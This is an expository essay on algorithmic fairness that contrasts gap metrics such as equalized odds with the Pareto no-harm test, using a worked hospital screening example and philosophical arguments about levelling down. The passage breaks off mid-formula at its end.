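# Pareto Improvement and Gap Metrics as Tests of Algorithmic Fairness Interventions

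## Two ways to judge a fairness intervention

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions are fair to different groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white patients. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a follow-up scan, and these systems often work better for some groups than for others. A fairness intervention is a change to a system's data, training or decisions that aims to make the system fairer between groups.

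There are two common ways to judge whether a fairness intervention has worked. One is to check whether it shrinks a gap metric, which is the difference between groups in some rate, such as the share of sick patients whom a screening model misses. The other is to check whether it leaves at least one group better off and no group worse off, which welfare economists call a Pareto improvement. The two tests often give the same result, but they can differ because a gap can shrink when the better-served group starts to do worse, and can widen while every group gains.

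Engineers can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the way the model learns, and post-processing leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its answers. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three methods as the most widely adopted, one for each point. Reweighting gives under-represented groups more weight in the training data. Adversarial debiasing trains the model so that its predictions depend less on attributes such as sex or race. Equalized odds processing adjusts the answers until the error rates are similar across groups.

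### A classifier and its errors

Most of this work concerns binary classifiers, models that give one of two answers about a person, such as sick or healthy, or likely to repay or not. In the disease example, the model usually computes a score, such as an estimated probability of disease, and flags the person as sick if the score reaches a cut-off. $Y$ is the person's true condition (1 if sick, 0 if healthy), and $\hat Y$ is the model's answer (1 if it flags the person, 0 if not). A false negative, or miss, is a sick person the model fails to flag. A false positive, or false alarm, is a healthy person it flags. Lowering the cut-off generally reduces misses and adds false alarms.

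Four rates summarise how the model behaves. The true positive rate is the share of sick people whom it flags, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1)$, and the false negative rate is the remaining share, the sick people whom it misses. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, $\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)$. The selection rate is the share of all people whom it flags, sick or healthy, $\Pr(\hat Y=1)$. Suppose that a hospital screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B:

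| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick people | 100 | 100 |
| Sick people flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 18% | 17% |

Accuracy, the overall share of right answers, hides most of this. The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 people in group A correctly, but so would a model that flags nobody, since 900 of them are healthy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make the same point about cancers that occur in less than 1% of the population. A classifier that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate for these cancers. The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. In cancer screening, they note, a false positive leads to some unnecessary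 checks or scans, while a false negative leaves a cancer undiagnosed and untreated.

A "positive" is whichever outcome is labeled 1, and it can be good or bad for the person being judged. In hiring, a positive is usually an offer, so a false negative denies someone an opportunity. In predicting loan default, the positive is often the default itself, so a false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan call this reversal a frequent source of confusion in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

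### Three gap metrics

A gap metric compares one of these rates between groups. Write $G$ for the group a person belongs to. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)$$

The matching gap is the absolute difference between the two sides, here 18 − 17 = 1 percentage point. The formula does not include the truth $Y$, and the best-known criticisms are based on this omission. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, points out that a lender could meet the requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, so long as the percentages match. The paper adds that demographic parity can rule out a model that is always right. If 200 people in group B were sick instead of 100, a perfect screening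 model would flag 10% of group A and 20% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points.

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in the same paper, compares only the people for whom $Y=1$:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)$$

Their example is lending, where people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. In screening, the same standard means that the model is equally likely to catch a sick person from either group. The gap in the hospital's model is 90 − 80 = 10 points. The gap is the same size whether one compares true positive rates or miss rates, because the two add up to 100% in each group.

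*Equalized odds*, the stricter criterion in that paper, adds the same requirement for healthy people, so that both the true and the false positive rates must match:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

There are now two differences, 10 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates. Chen and colleagues use a common summary, the average odds difference, which averages the two and gives 5 points here. The formula takes the absolute value only after adding the differences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. If group A had a true positive rate 10 points higher than group B's and a false positive rate 10 points lower, the gap would be zero, even though the model would serve group A better on both counts.

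When there are more than two groups, Chen and colleagues use the largest difference between any two. Many users of these metrics do not require exact parity, meaning a gap of zero. They may allow a gap of a few points, or require only that one group's selection rate be at least 80% of another's, a figure familiar from American discussions of discrimination law. There are dozens of other criteria, and some compare how often a flag is correct in each group.

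All three metrics compare rates between groups without specifying how high those rates should be. A model that flags everyone has parity on all three, as does a model that flags no one. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this for equalized odds, so they look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion. Mittelstadt and colleagues call most notions of group fairness underspecified for the same reason. Requiring equal recall (another name for the true positive rate), for example, does not determine what the recall should be.

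### Pareto improvement, dominance and the frontier

One test in welfare economics, the branch of economics that assesses how changes affect people's well-being, compares each party's situation before and after a change, without comparing the parties to each other. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). An option is *Pareto dominated* if switching from it to another available option would be a Pareto improvement. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of available options that are not Pareto dominated.

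To carry the test over to machine learning, researchers treat the groups as the parties and measure how badly off a group is by its group error, the model's average error or loss on the group's members. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, state dominance in these terms. Let $e_g$ be the error of group $g$ under one model and $e'_g$ its error under a rival model. The rival dominates when

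$$e'_g\le e_g \text{ for every group } g,\quad\text{and}\quad e'_g<e_g \text{ for at least one.}$$

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) argue in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* that fair machine-learning methods often produce dominated models, in which one group could do better without making any other group worse off. Such models commonly arise when engineers add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises.

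Judging an intervention also requires a baseline, usually the model before the intervention. Han and colleagues use a cruder baseline, such as a predictor that gives everyone the average outcome, and want a guarantee that no group does worse than under that predictor. This no-harm condition is slightly weaker than a Pareto improvement, since a change that makes no difference to anyone also meets it.

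The Pareto test often can't rank two models. If one group gains and another loses, neither model dominates the other, however large the gain or small the loss. The test also doesn't identify a single best model, because the frontier usually contains many, and some of them may be very unequal. Giving a whole pie to one person, for example, is on the frontier of ways to divide it, because any slice for someone else would have to come out of that person's share.

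Fairness research also uses a second kind of Pareto frontier, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies a frontier whose two axes are the decision-maker's utility and a fairness score, which can be a gap, such as the difference in selection rates. On that frontier, a decision-maker such as a bank or hospital cannot increase its own utility without worsening the fairness score, but some other option may still be better for every group.

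### One screening model and four interventions

Return to the hospital's model, which misses 10 of every 100 sick patients in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B. The groups are equal in size and have equally many sick members. Suppose also that false alarms stay where they are, so that misses alone decide how well a group fares. Four interventions are available:

| Option | Misses per 100 sick, group A | Misses per 100 sick, group B | Gap | Rank by gap | Pareto test against the baseline |
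|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | Worse |
| Q | 14 | 16 | 2 | 2 | No ranking |
| R | 9 | 15 | 6 | 3 | Better |
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 10 | 4 | – |
| S | 4 | 18 | 14 | 5 | Better |

P is the best of the four by the gap metric, and S is the worst, worse even than leaving the model alone. By the Pareto test, P is worse than the baseline because it adds 10 misses per 100 sick patients in group A and doesn't change the number in group B. R and S are both improvements because each lowers the misses in both groups. The Pareto test can't rank Q against the baseline, because Q leads to four fewer misses per 100 in group B but four more in group A, and the test has no rule for weighing one against the other.

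As long as group B remains the worse served, the gap narrows exactly when misses fall by more in B than in A. Under R, misses fall by 5 in B and by 1 in A, so the gap narrows by 4. Under S, they fall by 2 in B and by 6 in A, so the gap widens by 4, although patients in both groups are safer than before. Under P, the gap narrows by 10, entirely because of extra misses in group A. The order is the same under all three gap metrics because, with false alarms fixed and equally many sick people in each group, each gap is proportional to the difference in misses.

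The two tests conflict more sharply over Q and R. R has fewer misses than Q in both groups (9 against 14 and 15 against 16), but the gap metric ranks Q higher because its gap is smaller. The gap metric can therefore rank an option above one that dominates it. Of the five options, only R and S lie on the Pareto frontier, and the Pareto test cannot rank one above the other because S is better for group A and R is better for group B.

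Choosing between R and S requires a further principle. With 100 sick patients in each group, S misses 22 people and R misses 24, so a hospital that wanted the fewest misses overall would choose S. Minimax fairness, the rule of choosing the model with the lowest worst-group error, favours R, because its worse-served group has 15 misses per 100 instead of 18. P would miss 40 people, more than any other option. If the gap were the fairness score, P would still lie on a frontier of the kind Wilms and Heitz study, because no other option has a gap of zero.

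P is a case of *levelling down*, which means reducing a gap by making a better-off group worse off without benefiting any other group. The phrase comes from political philosophy, where it names an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. An audit that measures only gaps can miss levelling down completely. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), an audit can record a genuine fairness improvement while the model gets worse for everyone.

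Some writers on machine learning use the term more broadly. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply it even when the worse-off group gains, provided that the better-off group's loss was not necessary for that gain. They imagine a lung-cancer model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers first take the model's least confident "low risk" answers about Black patients and switch some of them to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and the developers continue until any further switch would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can still shrink it by switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which does nothing for Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues think many group fairness methods take both steps. If a report gives only the final gap, readers cannot tell how much each step contributed.

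Q could be a mixture of this sort. If the hospital could have had 10 misses in group A and 16 in group B, then the four additional misses in group A only narrowed the gap. If group B's misses could be reduced only by increasing group A's, Q is a trade-off between the groups, which raises different objections and needs a different defence. Which case applies depends on what other models the hospital could have built, and the figures for Q don't show that. Chen and colleagues use "levelling down" when the worse-off group gets no benefit, and "zero-sum trade-off" when one group's gains go with another's losses. In this narrower sense, P is levelling down but Q is not, because group B gained.

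People disagree about which of these verdicts should decide whether an intervention made a system fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes comparative accounts of fairness, which focus on how one group fares relative to another. The encyclopedia's *Egalitarianism* (2025) defines distributive egalitarians by their demand for equal shares of some good, which gives them a related reason to care about gaps. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group to rule out levelling down. Some people put the no-harm condition first. Others put the worst-off group first, through either minimax fairness or the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of what others have.

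## The case for equal rates across groups

People who judge systems by gap metrics usually think of fairness as comparative, meaning that whether a system treats one person fairly depends on how it treats others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished what a person is due regardless of others from what a person is due only in relation to them. Complaints about comparative treatment don't go away when a system improves for everyone. In the hospital example, option S makes patients in both groups safer, but group B's miss rate rises from 2 to 4.5 times group A's. A defender of gap metrics can welcome the gain in safety and still call S less fair than the baseline.

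The best-known complaint of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS had roughly the same overall error rate for Black and white defendants, but wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a flag was equally reliable for both races, because similar shares of flagged Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Researchers call this standard predictive parity.

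Equal error rates and predictive parity both compare groups, but a system can rarely meet both standards. When two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfectly accurate predictor can. Some philosophers, such as Brian Hedden, think that fairness requires a score to mean the same thing for every group but doesn't require equal error rates. Hertweck (2023), summarising a reply by Eleonora Viganò and colleagues, says that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most machine-learning systems in use.

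Defenders of equal error rates often argue that a decision-maker should care equally about each group. According to the encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King make this argument and treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Which errors matter depends on their consequences. COMPAS's extra false positives among Black defendants seem unfair if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to an offer of helpful services.

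### Claims, chances and averages

The philosopher John Broome's general theory of fairness might explain why error rates should be equal. Its central principle is that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro (2024) explains that a claim is a reason to give someone a good, arising from a duty owed to that person, for example because they need it. For Broome, satisfying claims is good, but fairness concerns how far each claim is satisfied compared with the others.

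Treating equal claims equally can conflict with avoiding waste when a good can't be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would treat their claims equally but waste the kidney. Broome proposes a lottery, which is partly fair because it gives the patients equal chances.

Sune Holm applies this idea to algorithms in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). One of his examples is an algorithm that helps general practitioners decide which patients should see a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Everyone who has the disease has an equal claim to a referral, but the doctors don't know who has it. On Holm's account, equal false negative rates give all of these patients the same chance of a referral. Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, set out the argument in three steps:

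1. When a decision-maker cannot satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, it is fair to give people with equal claims equal chances of the good.
2. Parity, applied to the right people and the right good, gives them equal chances.
3. So a decision-maker who achieves parity for the right people and the right good acts fairly.

On Holm's reading, supporters of equal error rates and supporters of predictive parity in the COMPAS dispute can share Broome's idea of fairness. They may disagree only about whether a person's claim comes from their actual condition or conduct, or from the prediction. Holm argues for the first, which favours equal error rates.

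A defender of parity could also use this argument to respond to the levelling-down objection. Castro notes that, on Broome's view, a lottery that gives each of two patients a 49% chance of a kidney, with a 2% chance that the kidney is destroyed, is as fair as one that gives each a 50% chance. The first lottery is worse only because it does less good. Similarly, a follower of Holm could say that option P, which closes the hospital's gap by adding misses in group A, is fair but still advise the hospital not to adopt it.

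Castro and Loi reject the second step. A false negative rate is a ratio for a whole group and need not match any member's chance of a false negative. Most of these systems are deterministic for practical purposes, so a person's data fixes the answer. In the hospital example, each sick patient's chance of a flag is then either 0 or 1. The 90% rate for group A means that 90 of the 100 sick patients have a chance of 1.

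The problem remains even when a system uses chance. Suppose that a lender approves 80% of creditworthy Black men and white women, but only 60% of creditworthy Black women and white men. If the four groups are equal in size, the approval rate is 70% each for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. The lender has parity by sex and by race, but a creditworthy Black woman still has a worse chance than a creditworthy Black man. Castro adds that equal rates give no guidance when some people have stronger claims than others, as when an agency gives therapy vouchers to people with different levels of need.

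This reply refutes Holm's argument as it stands, because equal averages don't imply equal chances. It doesn't refute Broome's principle, which Castro tries to connect to algorithms in another way. Castro argues that a kidney lottery can be fair even if the laws of physics already determine who will win, provided that nobody lost because of something irrelevant, such as having no friends at the hospital. The counterfactual test is whether the losers would have won if they had had friends there.

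Castro illustrates the test with a law school that admits applicants if it predicts a first-year grade average above 3.7. The school predicts 3.8 for a white man with an undergraduate average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150, and admits him. A causal model implies that an equally capable and conscientious Black woman would have had an average of 3.0 and a score of 145, because of obstacles such as stereotyping. The school would predict 3.5 for her and reject her. If only ability and conscientiousness give an applicant a claim to a place, the system is unfair.

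Nobody can observe these alternative histories directly, so Castro uses group rates only as evidence that a system may be responding to something irrelevant. The objection to Holm does not defeat this use of group rates, but the use makes parity less valuable as a target. If the gap is only a symptom of an unfair cause, the hospital could close it by changing its answers for group A and leave the cause in place.

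In *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, Castro and Loi themselves suggest another way to defend a concern with groups, which is to treat a group's rate as the chance faced by a hypothetical person who represents a social role. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that group metrics serve a different purpose from theories of justice, which usually describe what each individual should get. No real system gives everyone exactly that, so group metrics test whether the unavoidable departures from the ideal fall unfairly on one group.

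Hertweck and colleagues imagine a class of students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small one. Since there are few Cs, the grades vary little across the class, and a test of how equally the teacher treats individuals might not detect the bias. Comparing the groups' averages reveals it. They also imagine a bank clerk who decides who gets a loan by tossing a coin. The groups' averages are equal, but the loans have nothing to do with who can repay. They conclude that an evaluator needs both tests. Their argument is a better basis for gap metrics than Holm's, since it doesn't depend on individuals' chances, but it also means that parity alone can't show that a system is just.

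### Unequal errors and unequal standing

A gap may also matter because it reflects a group's place in society. Relational egalitarians hold that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, and that an equal distribution of goods is at most part of this. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) applies this view to machine learning, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes three kinds of social hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes stigmatise some groups. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give more weight to some groups' interests than to others'. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to the unaccountable power of others.

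Gap metrics are most directly relevant to whether groups have equal standing. If a hospital's model works worse for group B because its developers collected too few scans from B and never checked the results, the developers also treated the interests of patients in B as less important. Kong mentions face recognition systems that perform poorly on Black women and image classifiers that mistook South Asian wedding clothes for chain mail. A difference in error rates can be both a sign of a group's lower standing and one way an institution keeps that standing low.

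The argument only partly supports gap metrics. Kong mainly argues that measures of distribution miss many relational harms. When a translation program turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "He is a doctor", it reinforces a stereotype, but there may be no selection rate or miss rate to compare. And if the wrong is neglect, the remedy is to give the neglected group's interests their proper weight, which option P doesn't do.

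On a related account by Lazar and Stone, which the encyclopedia reports, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. This test requires improvement where there is a gap, but it may leave part of the gap open.

### What an auditor can learn from a gap

Gap metrics are also practical. Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because an auditor can test them using only each person's group, the model's answer or score, and the true outcome. For two groups and a yes-or-no model, the auditor needs only a table of eight counts. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's code or training data, which companies often keep private. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, or how to compare one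 patient's welfare with another's.

Comparing error rates across groups can also reveal neglect that one group's rate wouldn't show. If a model misses 20% of cases of a disease in one group, the disease might just be hard to detect. But if the same model misses only 10% in another group, the hospital has a reason to check how many scans it collected from each group and how well its measurements suit both.

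However, a gap alone does not show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues prove this for their own criterion with two imaginary scores. The first uses group membership, or a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home, to improve a prediction. The second uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay loans and differs between groups. Most people would find the first more troubling, but Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that score, group and outcome are related in the same way in both cases, which means no oblivious test can tell them apart.

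Choosing a metric also requires some view of what is good for people. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, compare a shortlist for job interviews with a test for a deadly disease. Every applicant in their example benefits from an interview, so it is reasonable to compare selection rates across groups. The treatment for the disease has severe side effects, so a positive result helps only people who would get the disease.

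Demographic parity can do harm when poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group. It would require doctors to treat fewer people in that group than the disease warrants, so some would go without preventive care they need because of an earlier injustice. So although an auditor doesn't need a full theory of welfare, they must still know whom each decision helps and whom it hurts.

### How equalized odds processing works

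To close a gap, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues changes only the rule that turns a trained model's scores into answers. The new rule is attribute-aware, meaning it may take a person's group into account.

The method begins with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Strict cut-offs give points near the bottom left, and lenient ones give points near the top right. If one group's curve lies above another's, the model distinguishes sick from healthy people better in that group.

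Separate cut-offs are enough to achieve equal opportunity. The hospital can choose a target true positive rate, say 85%, and set each group's cut-off to reach it. The method searches for the target with the lowest expected loss. Depending on the losses assigned to the two errors, this may raise the true positive rate in group B, lower it in group A, or do both.

Equalized odds is harder because both rates must match, so the two groups must sit at the same point on the graph. Separate cut-offs can achieve this only where the curves meet. They may meet only at the corners, where the model flags nobody or everybody, or at a point with far too many false alarms. In that case the method gives at least one group two cut-offs, a lower one $\underline t$ and an upper one $\overline t$. For a person with score $R$, the chance of a flag is

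$$\Pr(\tilde Y=1\mid R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R<\underline t\\ p & \text{if } \underline t<R<\overline t\\ 1 & \text{if } R>\overline t\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde Y$ is the adjusted answer. The group's rates then fall on the straight line between the two points on its curve, and a larger $p$ moves them towards the more lenient one. Random choice allows the method to reach points below a group's curve, where the model performs worse than it could.

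The hospital's original model has true positive rates of 90% in group A and 80% in group B, with equal false positive rates. Suppose B's curve lies below A's between the corners, and the hospital wants to keep B at its present point. The method must then lower A's true positive rate to 80% without changing A's false positive rate. The table shows how a fair coin ($p=\tfrac12$) could do this for A's 100 sick and 900 healthy patients.

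| Score in group A | Sick | Healthy | Original answer | New answer | Sick flagged after | Healthy flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper cut-off | 66 | 30 | Flag | Flag | 66 | 30 |
| Between the original and upper cut-offs | 24 | 60 | Flag | Coin | 12 | 30 |
| Between the lower and original cut-offs | 4 | 60 | No flag | Coin | 2 | 30 |
| Below the lower cut-off | 6 | 750 | No flag | No flag | 0 | 0 |
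| Total | 100 | 900 | | | 80 | 90 |

The figures in the last two columns are averages over many coin flips. The original rule flagged the first two rows, which contain 90 sick and 90 healthy patients. Under the new rule, 12 sick patients in the second row lose their flag and 2 in the third row gain one, so 10 fewer sick patients are flagged. False alarms stay at 90, because 30 healthy patients lose a flag and 30 gain one.

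Accuracy in group A falls only from 90% to 89%, but the number of missed patients doubles from 10 to 20. Nothing changes in group B. The two groups now have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which is the hospital's option P.

The method could use a different point, but it can't go above B's curve. Hardt and colleagues show that the best available combinations follow the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group for whom the model performs worst sets the limit for everyone. They present this as an advantage because a decision-maker who wants better performance has to improve predictions for that group, perhaps by collecting more informative data. They write that the criterion shifts "the burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker.

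How well the incentive works depends on who is harmed by the errors. A lender that turns away reliable borrowers loses business, so it has a motive to improve its model. In the hospital, the ten additional missed patients suffer most of the harm until somebody builds a better model.

### Are separate cut-offs and coin flips fair?

Weerts and colleagues take their title from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that equalized odds can be a reasonable standard, then examine what happens when an algorithm enforces it.

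They first consider separate cut-offs, which seem to hold people to different standards because of their group. For a calibrated score, meaning one that matches the real frequency of disease, the cut-off reflects a judgement about the costs of errors. If right answers cost nothing, the cheapest cut-off is

$$t^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease. Using 10% for one group and 20% for another amounts to saying that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm in the first group and only four times as bad in the second.

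Sometimes there is a good reason to use different cut-offs for different groups. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on appraisal scores, and biased managers have lowered the scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. Members of that group then need more ability than others to pass a single cut-off, and a lower cut-off for them restores a common standard. A lender might also be more lenient towards women if past injustice has raised their default rate, reasoning that wrongly refusing them does more harm. The encyclopedia reports that Robert Long similarly argues for different cut-offs where errors harm one group more than another.

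Neither argument justifies the particular cut-offs the algorithm sets. The algorithm maximizes predictive performance subject to parity, without information about how far managers lowered the appraisals or how much a refusal hurts. Weerts and colleagues also describe a disease that often has no symptoms in one group, so doctors find fewer of that group's cases. Lowering the cut-off would lead to more treatment in that group, but by assumption doctors can't tell from the evidence which of the additional patients would benefit.

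The coin is harder to defend because two patients with identical scans may get different answers. This conflicts with the idea that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike and be able to give reasons. Randomness also makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for a particular result. People find coin tosses less acceptable as the stakes rise.

*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2023), another version of the paper by Weerts and colleagues, considers two situations in which people accept random choice: when a procedure must be impartial, as in a military draft, and when a decision-maker can't tell which option is better. Neither situation applies when the hospital flips a coin for group A but not for group B.

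Hardt and colleagues' method flips a coin only for people whose scores lie between the two cut-offs, who may be the uncertain cases. Weerts and colleagues answer that a middling score may reflect a badly calibrated model or too little data, so the person's case may not be uncertain. The cut-offs can also be any distance apart. In the hospital example, the coin decides for 148 of the 1,000 patients in group A, and in an extreme case it could decide for everyone in a group.

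The coin also doesn't provide the equal chances that Broome's theory calls for. After the adjustment, 66 of the sick patients in group A are certain of a flag, 28 have an even chance and 6 have none. In group B, 80 are certain of a flag and 20 have no chance. Sick patients in both groups have an average chance of 80 percent, but the individual chances are distributed quite differently in each group.

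The hospital example also shows that enforcing equalized odds can fail to serve the reasons for wanting it. Weerts and colleagues think the standard is well supported when two groups have the disease equally often, the records are accurate, and the model predicts worse for one group. Nothing about the patients' health then explains why one group should suffer more errors. But a new cut-off can't make the scores more informative, so when the curves don't meet, the method can equalise both rates only by making predictions worse for the better-served group. This levelling down doesn't help the patients in the worse-served group.

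Scarcity changes this. If an employer can hold only 50 interviews, turning away a qualified applicant from one group opens a place that may go to a member of the disadvantaged group. Weerts and colleagues think past injustice could justify asking the better-off group to bear that loss. The same reasoning could apply to university places or to a lender with a fixed budget. It doesn't apply to the hospital, where failing to diagnose a patient in group A doesn't improve the diagnosis of anyone in group B.

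A defender of parity can also keep the metric but reject the coin flip as a way to meet it. The hospital could treat its 10-point gap as a reason to collect more scans from group B, or train a model that is accurate enough for both groups, as Weerts and colleagues suggest. This may fail if the available data can't predict the disease any better in group B. A hospital that still insisted on equalized odds would then have to argue that equality was worth ten more missed diagnoses in group A, a claim that some egalitarians accept and many of their critics find absurd.

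## The case for making no group worse off

Under option P, the hospital misses twice as many sick patients in group A as before, and nobody in group B gains. Critics who find this absurd usually appeal to the *Pareto principle*, which holds that a Pareto improvement is always a change for the better. Going from P back to the original model is a Pareto improvement, so the principle implies that the original model is better. In its usual form, the principle applies to the welfare of individual people. A weaker version covers only changes that make every person better off, so it is harder to deny.

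The usual argument for the principle appeals to unanimity. Suppose the hospital asks everyone affected by a change to vote on it, considering only how they themselves would fare. If some people gain and nobody loses, some will vote for the change and nobody will have a reason to vote against it. The hospital therefore doesn't have to decide whether one patient's gain outweighs another's loss.

A patient in group B might still object to option S because it leaves B further behind A, even though it catches more disease in both groups. If falling behind makes that patient's life worse, the harm should count in the measure of welfare, and S may not be a Pareto improvement. If it doesn't, a supporter of the principle will ask who would benefit if the hospital turned S down.

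### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Many people think that whether a policy is good depends partly on things other than welfare, such as whether rewards go to merit or punishments fit the crime. *Any Non‐welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that, given one technical assumption, such views conflict with even the weak version of the Pareto principle.

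Let $F$ be a rule that gives every possible situation a score. $F$ is *welfarist* if the score depends only on people's welfare, so that two situations get the same score whenever each person fares equally well in both. The technical assumption is continuity. It requires that there be some good that everyone wants more of, such as money, and that tiny changes in the amounts people have of it change the score only slightly. The proof is short:

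1. If $F$ is not welfarist, there are two situations $x$ and $x'$ in which each person has the same welfare, but $F(x)>F(x')$.
2. Start from $x'$ and give everyone a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of the good. In the new situation, $x'_\varepsilon$, everyone is better off than in $x'$, and therefore also better off than in $x$.
3. By continuity, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the score rises so little that $F(x'_\varepsilon)$ is still below $F(x)$.
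4. $F$ therefore ranks $x$ above $x'_\varepsilon$, although every person is better off in $x'_\varepsilon$.

Kaplow and Shavell give the example of two legal systems. Each person is equally well off under both, but punishments always fit the crime in the first and never do in the second. Someone who values fitting punishment for its own sake must prefer the first. That person would still prefer it if everyone in the second received one more cent, provided that they gave the cent less weight than fitting punishment.

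The same reasoning applies to the idea that a model should be attribute-blind, if blindness is valued for its own sake. Suppose an attribute-blind and an attribute-aware model are equally good for every patient, and the hospital prefers the blind one. If the aware model then becomes very slightly better for everyone, a hospital with continuous preferences will still choose the blind model, which is now worse for every patient. The theorem shows only that such a case is possible, not that hospitals often face one, and someone who cares enough about blindness could reject the Pareto principle.

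Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang (2003) published a comment on the article under the same title. They accepted the theorem for a society whose members' preferences are fixed. But social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking, usually also require a welfarist to use the same formula for turning welfare into a ranking, whatever preferences people have. For example, two countries might each judge policies by welfare alone, but one might give more weight to the worst-off because of its history. Each country is welfarist internally, but the difference between them depends on something other than welfare. Ruling out this kind of non-welfarism requires further assumptions, such as independence (roughly, that the ranking of two options depends only on information about those two).

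Kaplow and Shavell granted the point in their 2004 reply but called it irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they had in mind, from Aristotle's to Kant's, all require a single society to consider more than welfare, and the theorem covers such principles. Their reply seems right for debates about fair algorithms too, since someone who values blindness to group membership or punishment that fits the crime wants it to count in each decision.

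A more promising way out is to give up one of the assumptions. Howard Chang had already argued in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that the result applies only to theories that satisfy independence and continuity. A hospital could rank models by total welfare and use fairness only to break exact ties. This respects the Pareto principle but isn't continuous, and it gives fairness almost no influence because exact ties are so rare. Wai Chiu Woo (2018) also proved the theorem from a weaker assumption than continuity, called proximity preservation, which prevents a small error from having a large effect on the evaluation.

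If the hospital gives up independence, fairness can play a larger part in its choice. The hospital could first discard every option that another option dominates, then choose the fairest of the rest. Its choice between two models may then depend on which others are available, but it never picks a model when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

### Why a pure gap conflicts with the principle

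Judging the hospital's model by a gap in welfare breaks the Pareto principle because the score falls when the better-off group gains. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem doesn't apply here, since the gap uses only information about welfare.

Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the welfare of groups A and B, measured by how many of every 100 sick patients in each group the model flags. A pure gap metric scores a model as $-|u_A-u_B|$. The original model, with 90 and 80, scores −10. Option S, with 96 and 82, scores −14, although both groups do better.

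It is possible to care about the gap without breaking the principle, so long as one also cares about the levels. Consider the score

$$W=u_A+u_B-\lambda\,|u_A-u_B|,$$

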